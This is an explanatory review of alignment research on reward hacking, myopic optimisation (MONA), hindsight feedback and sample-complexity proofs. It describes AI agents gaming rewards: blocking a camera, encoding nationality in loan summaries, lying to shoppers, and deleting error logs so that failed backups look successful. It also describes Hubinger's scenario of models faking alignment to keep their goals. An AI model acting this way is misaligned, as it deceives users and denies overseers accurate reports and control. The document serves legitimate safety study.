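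The language model experiments had only two steps. To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per move. It is meant to push in only one box, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the blocking box too. If the intended solution takes 10 moves and the hack takes 25, the agent would earn 0.9 points for the intended solution and 1.75 for the hack.

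This environment let the researchers vary the horizon one move at a time. With accurate approval, a policy that looked one move ahead pushed in a single box, and policies with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

The researchers calculated that approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended. This made success with a horizon of one move almost automatic, so the results with random errors added to the approval are more informative. Large errors made the short-sighted policy fail more often, and a longer horizon helped. Even then, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without any hacking. With no approval at all, the policy needed a longer horizon to succeed but blocked the camera less often than with very inaccurate approval.

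In another test, MONA training began with a policy that always blocked the camera, and the policy learned to stop. MONA can therefore remove a hack that a policy has already learned, as well as keep a policy from discovering one. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, developers could safely optimise over a longer horizon, but outside a toy example they wouldn't know how many moves the shortest hack takes.

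### Approval that depends on outcomes

A developer can easily lose MONA's benefit by choosing the wrong kind of approval. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the monitor's score for a summary with the result of a rollout, in which an unchanged copy of the model made the loan decision. The training was still short-sighted, since it ignored the policy's own later decision. But the policy learned to hint at nationality in ways that influenced the copy, and the discrimination returned.

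The approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks useful to the overseer, not what happened after it. This means MONA can't use step labels generated automatically from rollouts, such as those Wang and colleagues used in mathematics, which makes it more expensive. An ordinary process reward model isn't enough by itself. In all these experiments, the ordinary policies also received step-level rewards, and they learned to hack because the training counted later rewards too.

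Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In a more permissive kind, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market. But traders who spotted the hidden nationality in a loan summary would predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. If the overseer instead plays out the whole task and uses its final reward, the result is ordinary RL.

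The original experiments don't show how far a developer can move along this scale before hacking returns. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this question using learned approval in the camera environment. It also explains why the method needs both halves. A short-sighted agent can still learn a hack that earns immediate reward, and an agent that plans many steps ahead can learn to influence its future approval.

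### The cost of a short horizon

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary RL, since it doesn't maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it can still improve on imitation. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from the next state onwards, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. But MONA can't easily learn a strategy whose value nobody foresees. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it beforehand.

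MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could write a program that recognised the inputs in its tests and returned the expected outputs without solving the problem. The length of a step therefore matters, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making it as large as the overseer can still judge accurately, but smaller than any action that could do unacceptable harm. If an agent could empty a bank account with one tool call, a step of one call would be too large.

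They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and suggested better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. The general advice rested on the limited abilities of those systems, so it needs to be reconsidered as agents become more capable.

### Judging after the consequences

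Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for feedback given in hindsight. A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. They therefore show raters a simulated outcome before asking for a judgement.

They tested this with a shopping assistant that could see all the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid €500 when the cheapest was €400 had a utility of 0.8.

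Suppose none of the televisions has the resolution a customer needs, but the assistant claims that one does. The customer believes it, expects a utility close to 1 and rates the conversation highly, but the actual utility is −1. If the assistant answers honestly, the customer buys nothing and gets a utility of 0, but may give a lower rating at the time. Liang and colleagues call the customer's expectation the foresight value. Their alternative, the hindsight value, uses a simulator's estimate of the outcome. As long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the assistant can't gain by misleading it, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

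A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as the customer, the judge and the simulator in training. The assistants were much smaller Llama models, each trained on 10,000 comparisons per task. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero, whereas both rose with hindsight feedback. The researchers saw a similar pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses.

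They then tested shopping assistants on 200 people. Half used the model trained on immediate feedback, and half used the model trained on hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
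| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed its customers immediately after the conversation would have judged these assistants equally good. But the study was artificial, because participants weren't spending their own money and chose from a few fixed questions with prewritten answers. People also took part only in the testing, while Llama supplied the feedback for training.

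Ratings given in hindsight can also miss errors that have no visible outcome. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that the assistant had talked them out of a suitable product. An assistant that wrongly discouraged purchases might therefore still get good ratings.

Liang and colleagues trained the models only on shopping but also tested them on general questions. On one measure of sycophancy, hindsight training lowered the rate from 68.5% to 66.7%, while immediate feedback raised it to 70.0%. An average score for avoiding made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. The changes were small, but hindsight training did better on both measures.

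Farquhar and colleagues think hindsight feedback fixes a single-step hack but makes multi-step ones possible. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they recommend keeping foresight feedback and finding other ways to help raters recognise bad steps. Their loan experiment shows why, since the policy could manipulate the outcome even when an unchanged copy of the model produced it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the outcome in one experiment is better evidence than the outcome in the other. The customer wanted to know whether the television had the right resolution, which is exactly what the outcome shows, and the assistant can't change it. In the loan environment, the label rewards discrimination, so any feedback based on it teaches discrimination. Hindsight works best when the outcome is a good measure of what people want and the policy can't tamper with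 it. Few long tasks fully meet both conditions. For example, a locked hotel is reliable evidence against the booking, but a trip agent that also handles complaints could stop that evidence from reaching the developer.

User feedback is particularly easy for a model to influence, because the rater is the person it has been talking to. Both teams cite *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, as evidence that language models can learn to exploit their reward. If training also rewards the model for ratings given at the end of long conversations, it can use its early turns to make the user easier to please later. MONA would remove the incentive to do this, but a single deceptive answer that pleased the user would still earn a high rating.

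### What long training horizons teach

In all the hacks above, the model gets its reward before the training episode ends. Researchers disagree about whether training on long tasks will also produce models with goals that extend beyond the episode.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that it might. His argument has four steps:

1. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on long tasks in the world, such as running a company. In these tasks, gaining resources and power helps with almost any goal.
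2. Enough training of this kind is likely to create a coherent agent that pursues long-term goals, whereas small amounts of RL mostly bring out characters that the model already learned from its original text.
3. Most such agents would pretend to share their developers' goals, so that training leaves their own goals unchanged.
4. Once a model does this, training on outcomes puts no further pressure on its goals, which can stay or become arbitrarily bad.

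In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%, the highest of the three risks he considered. In late 2025 he still found it the most concerning, though he thought developers had barely encountered it because they did little training on long-term real-world goals. He expected this to change. Vending-Bench, for example, tests how well a model runs a business over a long period, and training on a similar task would directly reward the model for gathering resources and influence.

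Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper and head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, finds such arguments plausible but not convincing enough to expect catastrophe by default. Speaking for himself in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he agreed that inaccurate feedback could easily teach models to deceive. But he didn't expect developers to train on year-long tasks, and suggested "a week or a month at most". A model trained on week-long tasks, he argued, should learn to take opportunities to raise its score by the end of the week, and taking over the world would help only with a much longer-term goal.

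Wiblin, who conducted the interview, puts the horizon at a week at most "for now" in his published summary. In the transcript, Shah was predicting future training, so a later increase from a day to a week wouldn't contradict his prediction, but a move to year-long tasks would. OpenAI's newest long-running models can reportedly work for days or weeks, but how long a model runs in use doesn't show what horizon it was trained on.

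Shah's prediction also depends on how training ends an episode. Suppose a model runs a shop for a week, and its reward is the money in the till on Sunday evening. A model that cares only about this reward will stop reordering stock on Friday. A model that wants the shop to prosper for years will keep ordering and finish with less money, so training will gradually favour the short-term goal. But if the reward also includes the shop's prospects, the two models may behave the same way and earn the same reward. Training then can't distinguish them, and the model could acquire whichever goal is easier to learn. Shah acknowledges that behaviour learned on short tasks might generalise to longer ones, and that no argument rules this out.

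Hubinger's last two steps are also open to doubt. An agent with long-term goals that its developers would approve of has less to hide, and the argument doesn't show that training on outcomes makes bad goals more likely than good ones. Shah points out that seeking resources or protecting one's goals isn't by itself evidence of a bad goal, since well-intentioned agents would often do the same. In step 4, developers could look for evidence other than outcomes. Hubinger himself recommends doing so through interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

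Their estimates conflict less than their difference in emphasis suggests. A 20–25% chance is high for a catastrophe but still means it is less likely than not, and Shah considers the risk serious enough to work on full-time. Both also think the mostly good behaviour of current models is weak evidence about this problem, because people can still follow what these models do.

MONA's experiments can't show whether a policy is seeking reward or has longer-term goals, because either kind of policy might block the camera. A better test would be to train a policy on episodes of fixed length, then let it choose between more reward during the episode and a benefit that arrives afterwards. Hubinger wants researchers to study long-horizon training in models deliberately built this way before such training becomes common.

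## Proofs about what can be learned from step and trajectory feedback

Between 2023 and 2026, several groups proved results about how many comparisons or labelled trajectories a learner needs to find a good policy, and how that number grows when the feedback covers a whole trajectory instead of each step. Unlike training experiments, which show what a particular method did to particular models, proofs can cover every possible method, but they apply only where their assumptions hold.

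Their positive results guarantee an ε-optimal policy, one whose average total reward is within ε of the best achievable. This reward is the one assumed to underlie the raters' choices. If the trip agent's raters care only about price, the theorem guarantees a nearly minimal average price, even if some travellers are locked out of their hotels.

The proofs about comparisons assume a known formula for the raters' choices and a true reward that is in the model class, the set of reward functions that the learner considers. The second assumption fails if, for example, the learner scores trips only by price and arrival time but the raters also care about the hotel's opening hours. Proofs about fixed datasets also assume coverage, and their results depend heavily on how they measure it.

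### Two measures of coverage

Suppose an agent fills in an online form with ten yes/no fields, one per step, and each field has one right answer. The training data are forms that people filled in at random.

State-action concentrability compares how often the policy and the data take each action in each state, and keeps the largest ratio:

C_sa = max over steps, states s and actions a of P(policy reaches s and takes a) / P(data reach s and take a)

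Suppose the state records only which field the agent has reached. The ideal policy gives the right answer in every field, and half of the answers to each field in the data are right, so C_sa is 2. Trajectory concentrability, C_traj, is the same ratio for whole trajectories. The ideal policy always produces a fully correct form, and one in 1,024 forms in the data is fully correct, so C_traj is 1,024. With fifty fields, C_sa is still 2, but C_traj is about 10^15.

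A theorem that needs data in proportion to C_traj is therefore of little use for long tasks, while one that needs data in proportion to C_sa can be useful. But C_sa can be as large as C_traj if the state includes the whole history, as it does for a language model that reads all the text so far. At the tenth field, the state then contains the nine earlier answers. Only one in 1,024 forms in the data has the right nine answers followed by the right tenth, so C_sa is also 1,024.

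Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) acknowledge in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the two measures essentially coincide in the usual setup for language models, where each token is an action. The favourable theorems help most when many histories lead to the same state, as with a robot whose next move depends only on its position. Anyone applying them to a language model agent has to argue that most of the history doesn't matter.

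### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues at Princeton asked whether learning from comparisons is harder than learning from rewards. They built an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory and these functions all give roughly the same value, the interface returns that value without consulting the raters. Otherwise, it has raters compare the trajectory many times with a fixed reference trajectory and converts the result into a reward. If the raters prefer the new trajectory 73% of the time, its reward under the Bradley-Terry model is 1 point higher than the reference's.

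With this interface, RLHF is hardly more difficult than ordinary reinforcement learning, in the sense that the algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards and the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of trajectories it tries. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward is.

The number of comparisons can still be enormous when raters judge whole trajectories. The bound grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the formula that turns reward gaps into probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 1/α² is about 26 if gaps never exceed 1 point, as with single steps worth up to 1 point each, and about 10^43 if whole trajectories can differ by 50 points. Raters almost always pick the better of two very unequal trajectories, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap. For example, they would pick the worse trajectory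 about 45 times in a million if it were 10 points worse, and 6 times in a million if it were 12 points worse.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis could weaken this dependence. Jia and colleagues' theorem for comparisons has a similar exponential factor, which they consider a fundamental feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Both may be right, since the factor matters less if raters mostly compare trajectories of similar quality.

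An example adapted from Wang and colleagues shows why the learner has to know the raters' formula. Suppose a trip can turn out great, ordinary or ruined. Raters prefer great to ordinary trips 70% of the time, ordinary to ruined 80% of the time, and great to ruined 90.3% of the time. Bradley-Terry fits these choices with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but a formula with a different curve fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

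Now the agent has to choose between a certain ordinary trip and a gamble with a 61% chance of a great trip and a 39% chance of a ruined one. The gamble's average reward is −0.024 under Bradley-Terry and +0.005 under the other formula, so the best choice depends on which formula is true. More comparisons of these outcomes can't settle it. (In the published example the two chances are the other way round, which makes the gamble worse under both formulas. Swapping them gives the intended conflict.)

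Perfectly consistent raters cause the same difficulty. If they always rank great trips above ordinary ones and ordinary trips above ruined ones, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit their choices, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between a great and a ruined trip averages −0.25 under the first set of rewards, which is worse than an ordinary trip, and +0.25 under the second, which is better. This matters for rare disasters, because nearly everyone would rather have an ordinary trip than be stranded, and unanimous choices don't show how many great trips would make up for one stranded traveller. A developer could find out by asking raters about gambles, but the comparisons in this theory are always between two trajectories that actually happened.

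### Step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues study fixed datasets in which each trajectory comes with only its total reward, and they assume that this total is a sum of step rewards. Their method has four parts:

1. Split the dataset in half.
2. On one half, find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals.
3. Use these fitted rewards to label every step in the other half.
4. Run any algorithm that learns from step rewards on the newly labelled data.

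Errors in the fitted rewards can't cancel out on every form, because people filled in these forms at random. Suppose the fit is 0.1 too high for a "yes" in field 3 and 0.1 too low for a "yes" in field 7. A form with "yes" in both fields has the right total, but half the forms have a "yes" in exactly one of the two, and their totals are off by 0.1. The fit can only match those totals by correcting the errors.

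Jia and colleagues generalise this argument. They assume that whoever produced the data chose each action based only on the current state. What happens before a frequently visited state then varies independently of what happens after it, so errors before and after that state can't keep cancelling. If people had always given fields 3 and 7 the same answer, the error could have survived.

The fitted rewards predict any policy's average total to within ε once the number of trajectories reaches the order of

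C_sa · H³ · log(size of the model class) / ε²

This contains C_sa instead of C_traj, and for the fifty-field form C_sa is 2 while C_traj is 10^15. In the simplest version, the data have to cover every policy the learner might choose. A more cautious version evaluates each policy with an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data, so the data only have to cover the best policy.

Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in H, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But H³ is 125,000 when H is 50, so a polynomial factor can determine whether a project is feasible. The theorem is compatible with the advantage Lightman and colleagues measured for human step labels in mathematics.

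They also examined step labels made from rollouts. A label can record the chance of success after a step, as in *Math-Shepherd*, or the change in that chance, as in *Rewarding Progress*. Suppose a coding agent can rewrite a program or patch it. After a rewrite, the rollout policy succeeds 50% of the time, because it picks the right next move, which always works, only half the time. After a patch, it succeeds 90% of the time whatever it does next. Since it chooses a rewrite or a patch equally often, its chance of success at the start is 70%.

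If training adds up the chances, a rewrite followed by the right move scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and a patch scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so training favours the patch. If it adds up the changes in those chances, the rewrite scores −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 and the patch scores 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, so training favours the rewrite, which is the better choice for an agent that knows the right move. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the changes always leads to the best policy, whichever policy makes the rollouts, as long as the estimates are accurate in the states that matter. This is because the changes along a trajectory add up, on average, to its final success minus the chance at the start, which is the same for every policy.

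### An agent that collects its own data

An agent that explores for itself doesn't depend on an existing dataset, but it has to decide what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty by coverability, C_cov, which describes how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies under consideration. Its algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy from total rewards in about C_cov · d · H³ / ε² trajectories, where d describes the size of the model class. That is roughly H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

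Their algorithm estimates the rewards and the value of future states together. They show that fitting a reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because an inaccurate reward model can keep the agent away from the states where feedback would correct it. RLHF for language models usually fits the reward model first. Collecting fresh comparisons from newer policies, as Anthropic did, should reduce this danger but has no such proof.

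Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step problem in which total rewards are far less useful than step rewards. With step rewards, a learner needs about d²/ε² trajectories, where d is now the number of dimensions of the reward. With totals alone, the number grows exponentially in d, even though the learner knows in advance where every action leads.

Such a problem is like turning d dials towards a hidden setting. In the first step, the agent earns more the closer it gets, and in the second it earns correspondingly less, unless it was already very close. The agent can tell from the first reward which way to turn the dials, but the total is the same for almost all settings, and the share close enough to give a different total shrinks exponentially as d grows. With 50 dials and ε = 0.1, the formula for step rewards gives 250,000 trajectories, ignoring constants. The theorem doesn't specify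 the constant in the exponent for totals, so we can't calculate a comparable figure, but the number of trajectories needed soon becomes impractical as d increases.

### The cost of one label per trajectory

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, return to fixed datasets and find how the number of trajectories needed grows with the horizon H. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so a trajectory's total reward is between 0 and H. The recorded label may be noisy but must be correct on average. Their algorithm needs about C_sa · H⁴ / ε² trajectories, and they prove that any algorithm needs at least order H⁴/ε² in the worst case.

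The problem behind this lower bound resembles filling in the form. It has one state per step and two actions, every action has a known result, and the data cover everything well. The problem is hard because the labels are noisy, as a rough calculation shows. If the right answer in a field raises the average total by Δ and the noise is as large as H, a learner needs about (H/Δ)² forms to detect the difference. Getting many of the H fields wrong lowers the average total by about H · Δ, so for a total loss of ε, Δ is about ε/H. The number of forms needed is then about H⁴/ε².

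With separate labels for each step, the noise is at most 1, and the same calculation gives only H²/ε². Ren and Xie cite an earlier proof that other problems can require at least H³/ε² even with step rewards. They attribute the additional factor of H under trajectory feedback to compressing H signals into one label. This compression increases the amount of data needed here only because the label is noisy. If the total were the exact number of right answers on a fifty-field form, about fifty different forms would be enough to solve for every field.

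Comparisons of whole trajectories give the same dependence on H, apart from constants that describe how well raters can tell trajectories apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those constants may contain the exponential factor discussed above.

### When every step has to succeed

So far, each right answer added something to the total. Now suppose the website accepts the form only if all fifty answers are right, and otherwise rejects it without explanation. Ren and Xie call this an all-success objective. If r_h is 1 when step h succeeds and 0 when it fails, the outcome is a product:

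r_1 · r_2 · … · r_H

A random form has about a 1 in 10^15 chance of being accepted. A dataset of a million random forms has about a one in a billion chance of including an accepted one. A million rejections rule out only a million combinations, so they provide almost no information about any single field.

Ren and Xie prove that for some problems of this kind, every learner with n trajectories falls short of the best success rate by at least

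¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

on average. To get within 1/8 of the best rate, a learner needs at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, or about 3 × 10^14 when H is 50. This holds although C_sa is at most 2 and every action has a predictable result. There is no noise to average out in the form example, so cleaner labels wouldn't help.

At H = 50, ignoring constants, H⁴ is about 6 million and 2^H is about 10^15. Collecting that many trajectories at one per second would take ten weeks and 36 million years, respectively. The two figures are for different levels of accuracy, since H⁴/ε² with ε = 1 means coming within 1 point out of 50, so the comparison shows only how fast they grow with H. 2^H is smaller than H⁴ at H = 10 and equal to it at H = 16, but at H = 100 it is about 10^30, while H⁴ is 100 million.

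### How the results fit together

The papers measure reward on different scales, so their formulas look more different than they are. Jia et al. and Chen et al. assume the total reward lies between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie let it reach H. An error of 1 point out of 50 is equivalent to 0.02 out of 1, so H⁴/ε² on the longer scale becomes H²/ε² on the shorter one. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the model class.

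| Result | Data | Feedback | As published | With totals between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, sufficient | Fixed | Total | C_sa · H³/ε² | C_sa · H³/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues, sufficient | Agent's own | Total | C_cov · H³/ε² | C_cov · H³/ε² |
| Ren and Xie, sufficient | Fixed | Noisy total | C_sa · H⁴/ε² | C_sa · H²/ε² |
| Ren and Xie, necessary in the worst case | Fixed | Success of every step | 2^H | 2^H |

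When both results are put on the same scale, Ren and Xie's method therefore needs H times fewer trajectories than the formula of Jia and colleagues suggests.

The exponential results don't contradict the others because each concerns a problem that violates a condition the others require. In the problem with the dials, the total is still a sum of step rewards, but there are too many actions for any dataset of reasonable size to cover. C_cov must be exponential in d, or the positive theorem would contradict the exponential result. Step rewards avoid this difficulty because they let the learner draw conclusions about actions it never tried. In the all-success problem, coverage is excellent, but the objective isn't a sum of step rewards.

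### Never taking a forbidden action

A rule such as "never take a forbidden action" is an all-success objective. Each step scores 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden, and the run follows the rule only if the product of the scores is 1. An agent that takes one forbidden action in fifty steps gets 98% of the maximum sum, but its product is 0. A proof that an agent's summed reward is nearly optimal therefore doesn't show that the agent follows such a rule.

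Some such rules may still be learnable from outcomes, despite the similarity. In Ren and Xie's hard problem, nearly every run in the data fails. But if an agent chooses an allowed action 99% of the time, about 60% of its fifty-step runs contain no forbidden action (assuming independent steps), so labels for whole runs carry plenty of information. The lower bound is most relevant to long tasks in which current agents almost always make at least one mistake, because the data then contain hardly any successful runs.

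More detailed feedback can make the hard problem easy. If the website marked each field right or wrong, you could learn all fifty answers from a single form. Ren and Xie point out that researchers who multiply step scores in mathematics also have an all-success objective. Those researchers, however, can train on step labels.

Feedback on groups of steps helps too. Suppose the website checks the fifty fields in ten blocks of five and reports whether each block is correct. A randomly filled block is correct in one of 32 attempts on average, so 200 random forms have a 98% chance of containing a correct version of every block. An agent could get similar feedback from intermediate checks, such as testing a program after each change instead of only at the end.

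A developer can also have the label record how many forbidden actions a run contained, which makes the objective a sum over steps again. If the best policy takes none, a policy within 0.01 of it takes at most 0.01 forbidden actions per run on average, so at most 1% of its runs contain any. With H = 50, the general formula gives about 6 × 10^10 trajectories for this accuracy, ignoring constants. That is still far too many to collect, although labels with little noise should require many fewer. Someone must also count the violations reliably, which takes much of the same work as labeling each step.

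Ren and Xie use two coefficients to describe what makes an objective learnable from outcomes. The reward process coefficient, κ, is the largest possible ratio of the difference between two sets of step rewards to the difference between the resulting outcomes. For example, two versions of the fifty-field form might have different right answers in one field. If the label counts right answers, the two versions give different labels for every completed form, and κ is 1. If the label only records acceptance, they give different labels for two completed forms out of 10^15, and κ is at least 5 × 10^14.

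The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ, measures how much harder it becomes to tell right answers from wrong ones when the learner works backwards from later steps to earlier ones. If the remaining steps have only a 1% chance of success, a right answer now raises the estimated chance from 0 to 0.01, so right and wrong answers look nearly the same. When the objective is a sum over steps, this loss doesn't occur and χ is 1. If κ and χ are both moderate and the objective has a suitable step-by-step form, the number of trajectories that Ren and Xie's generalised algorithm needs grows only polynomially in H. Step labels make κ unnecessary, but χ can still matter. Ren and Xie leave open which practically useful objectives meet these conditions.

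### A bound for single responses

The theorems above are about whether a learner can find a good policy at all. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for single responses, a trained policy's score on its training prompts is also a good estimate of its score on new ones. The proof relies on stability, meaning that replacing one training prompt hardly changes the trained policy's score on any prompt. The policy therefore can't depend much on the particular prompts it saw.

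With n training prompts, the gap between the learned policy and the best policy under the KL penalty is of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it. The result assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. It also assumes that the features seen in training cover all those that could occur, except for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

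The usual proofs assume that training finds the exact optimum. Li and colleagues also analyse policies trained by gradual updates, which is closer to practice. When each update uses one prompt, their bound reaches order 1/√n only after about n⁴ steps, where n is the number of prompts. For the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last stage, that is about 10^18 steps, so this bound can't explain why real training works as quickly as it does. Their experiments were simulations with 24 and 32 features, and the results matched the predicted rates.

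Although the title mentions human feedback, the analysis gives the learner the true rewards instead of having it learn them from comparisons, so it doesn't cover over-optimisation of an imperfect reward model. Li and colleagues warn that relying on the bound in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate alignment errors if the reward isn't linear. Each prompt gets only one response (H = 1), so the bound also doesn't cover mistakes that build up over a long conversation.

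### Raters who are wrong or cannot see

All these theorems assume that the feedback comes from the true reward and that raters choose the worse trajectory only through random error. Enough data averages out random errors, but not systematic ones. If raters consistently prefer agreement to accuracy, the reward that explains their choices is a reward for agreement, and a theorem about that reward guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal at agreeing with them.

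The theorems also assume that raters see everything that happened, however long the run. Suppose an agent backs up a company's files every night, and the rater sees only the log. The backup fails on 30% of nights. The rater scores each night by the estimated chance that the backup worked, which is 0.9 if the log shows no errors and 0 if it shows one. An agent that reports every failure gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. An agent that deletes the error messages gets 0.9, though just as many backups fail. Collecting more ratings only makes the learner more likely to favor deleting the messages.

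*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation. It models raters who see only part of what happened and judge what they believe happened, and it proves conditions under which RLHF produces policies that make their performance look better than it is. RLHF can also produce policies that give up some real performance to make a good impression. A developer who knows exactly what the raters saw and how they drew conclusions from it can sometimes recover the true reward. In other cases, several rewards fit the feedback equally well, however much of it there is, and raters need to see more. In the backup example, they could restore a few files before giving a score.

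## Proofs and calculations about rare failures over many steps

A policy with a nearly optimal average reward can still occasionally take an unacceptable action, and a long run has many steps at which this can happen. How often it happens depends on how likely the action remains after training and on the number of steps.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty implies that finite rewards make behaviours more or less probable but do not eliminate any that the reference policy could produce.

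Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers wrongly deletes a file in 1% of its steps before preference training. If a wrong deletion lowers the reward by 5 points and β = 1, as in the overspending example, the rate falls to about 0.007% per step at the optimum.

A developer who tests 1,000 single steps has about a 7% chance of seeing a wrongful deletion. If the steps are independent and p is the rate per step, a run of H steps contains at least one wrongful deletion with probability 1 − (1 − p)^H, which is about 49% for 10,000 steps.

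If the reward model is right, lowering β to 0.5 cuts the chance of a wrongful deletion in a 10,000-step run from 49% to about 0.5%. But suppose that in one situation out of a hundred the reward model fails to detect that a file matters and gives both actions the same score. In those situations the deletion rate stays at 1% for every β, which adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate per step. That alone gives a 10,000-step run a 63% chance of a wrongful deletion.

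The chance of at least one wrongful deletion also depends on whether the penalty of 5 applies to every deletion or only once to a run that contains any. The table shows this chance at the optimum, with β = 1 and independent steps in the reference policy.

| Steps in the run | Penalty for each deletion | One penalty for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.6% | 99.4% |

The reference policy completes 1,000 steps without a wrongful deletion about 4 times in 100,000. A single penalty per run makes these clean runs 148 times as probable relative to the others, but they still make up less than 1% of runs. With a separate penalty for each deletion, a typical run with ten deletions loses 50 points instead of 5. A developer who gives one label per run therefore needs a larger penalty or a smaller β as runs get longer.

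### What a clean test rules out

Nobody knows the exact failure rate, so developers have to estimate it by testing. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent steps is 63%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

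To show that at most 1% of 1,000-step runs contain a failure, a developer needs about 300,000 steps without a failure. Testing 300 complete runs takes the same number of steps and is better evidence, because it doesn't require the steps within a run to be independent and it includes situations that an agent reaches only late in a run. Either way, the tests have to resemble real use, and someone has to recognise every failure.

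The number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. Showing that a system fails at most once in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure. Even for ordinary task success, where failures are common, METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that it had too little data to confidently measure the length of tasks that models can complete 95% of the time.

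### When steps are not independent

Failures may come in clusters. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes files only when a disk is nearly full, which happens in 1% of its 10,000-step runs, and that it makes about 68 wrongful deletions in each of those runs. The average rate per step is the same as before, but only 1% of runs contain a wrongful deletion instead of 49%. No matter how the failures depend on each other, the chance of at least one in a run can't exceed H times the average rate per step, or 68% in this example.

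One failure can also make the next more likely. If each wrongful deletion is followed by another half of the time, perhaps because the agent tries to tidy up, 49% of runs still contain at least one wrongful deletion, but each incident involves two files on average. But if the agent notices and restores nine out of ten files, the chance of a lasting loss falls from 49% to about 7%. METR's researchers saw newer models adapt to their mistakes more often than older ones, instead of repeating the same failed action.

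In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's chance of an ordinary task failure is constant for each minute a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. This model fitted METR's data about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a curve of this kind fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

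But a success curve can give that impression even when the risk is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a success rate that halves with every 100 minutes of task length, and half are hard, with a rate that halves every 10. Overall, 72% of ten-minute tasks and 56% of twenty-minute tasks succeed. The survival rate therefore seems to rise from 72% in the first ten minutes to 78% in the next ten, although the risk never changes within either kind of task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual success curves, however precisely measured, can never rule out a risk that rises within each task.

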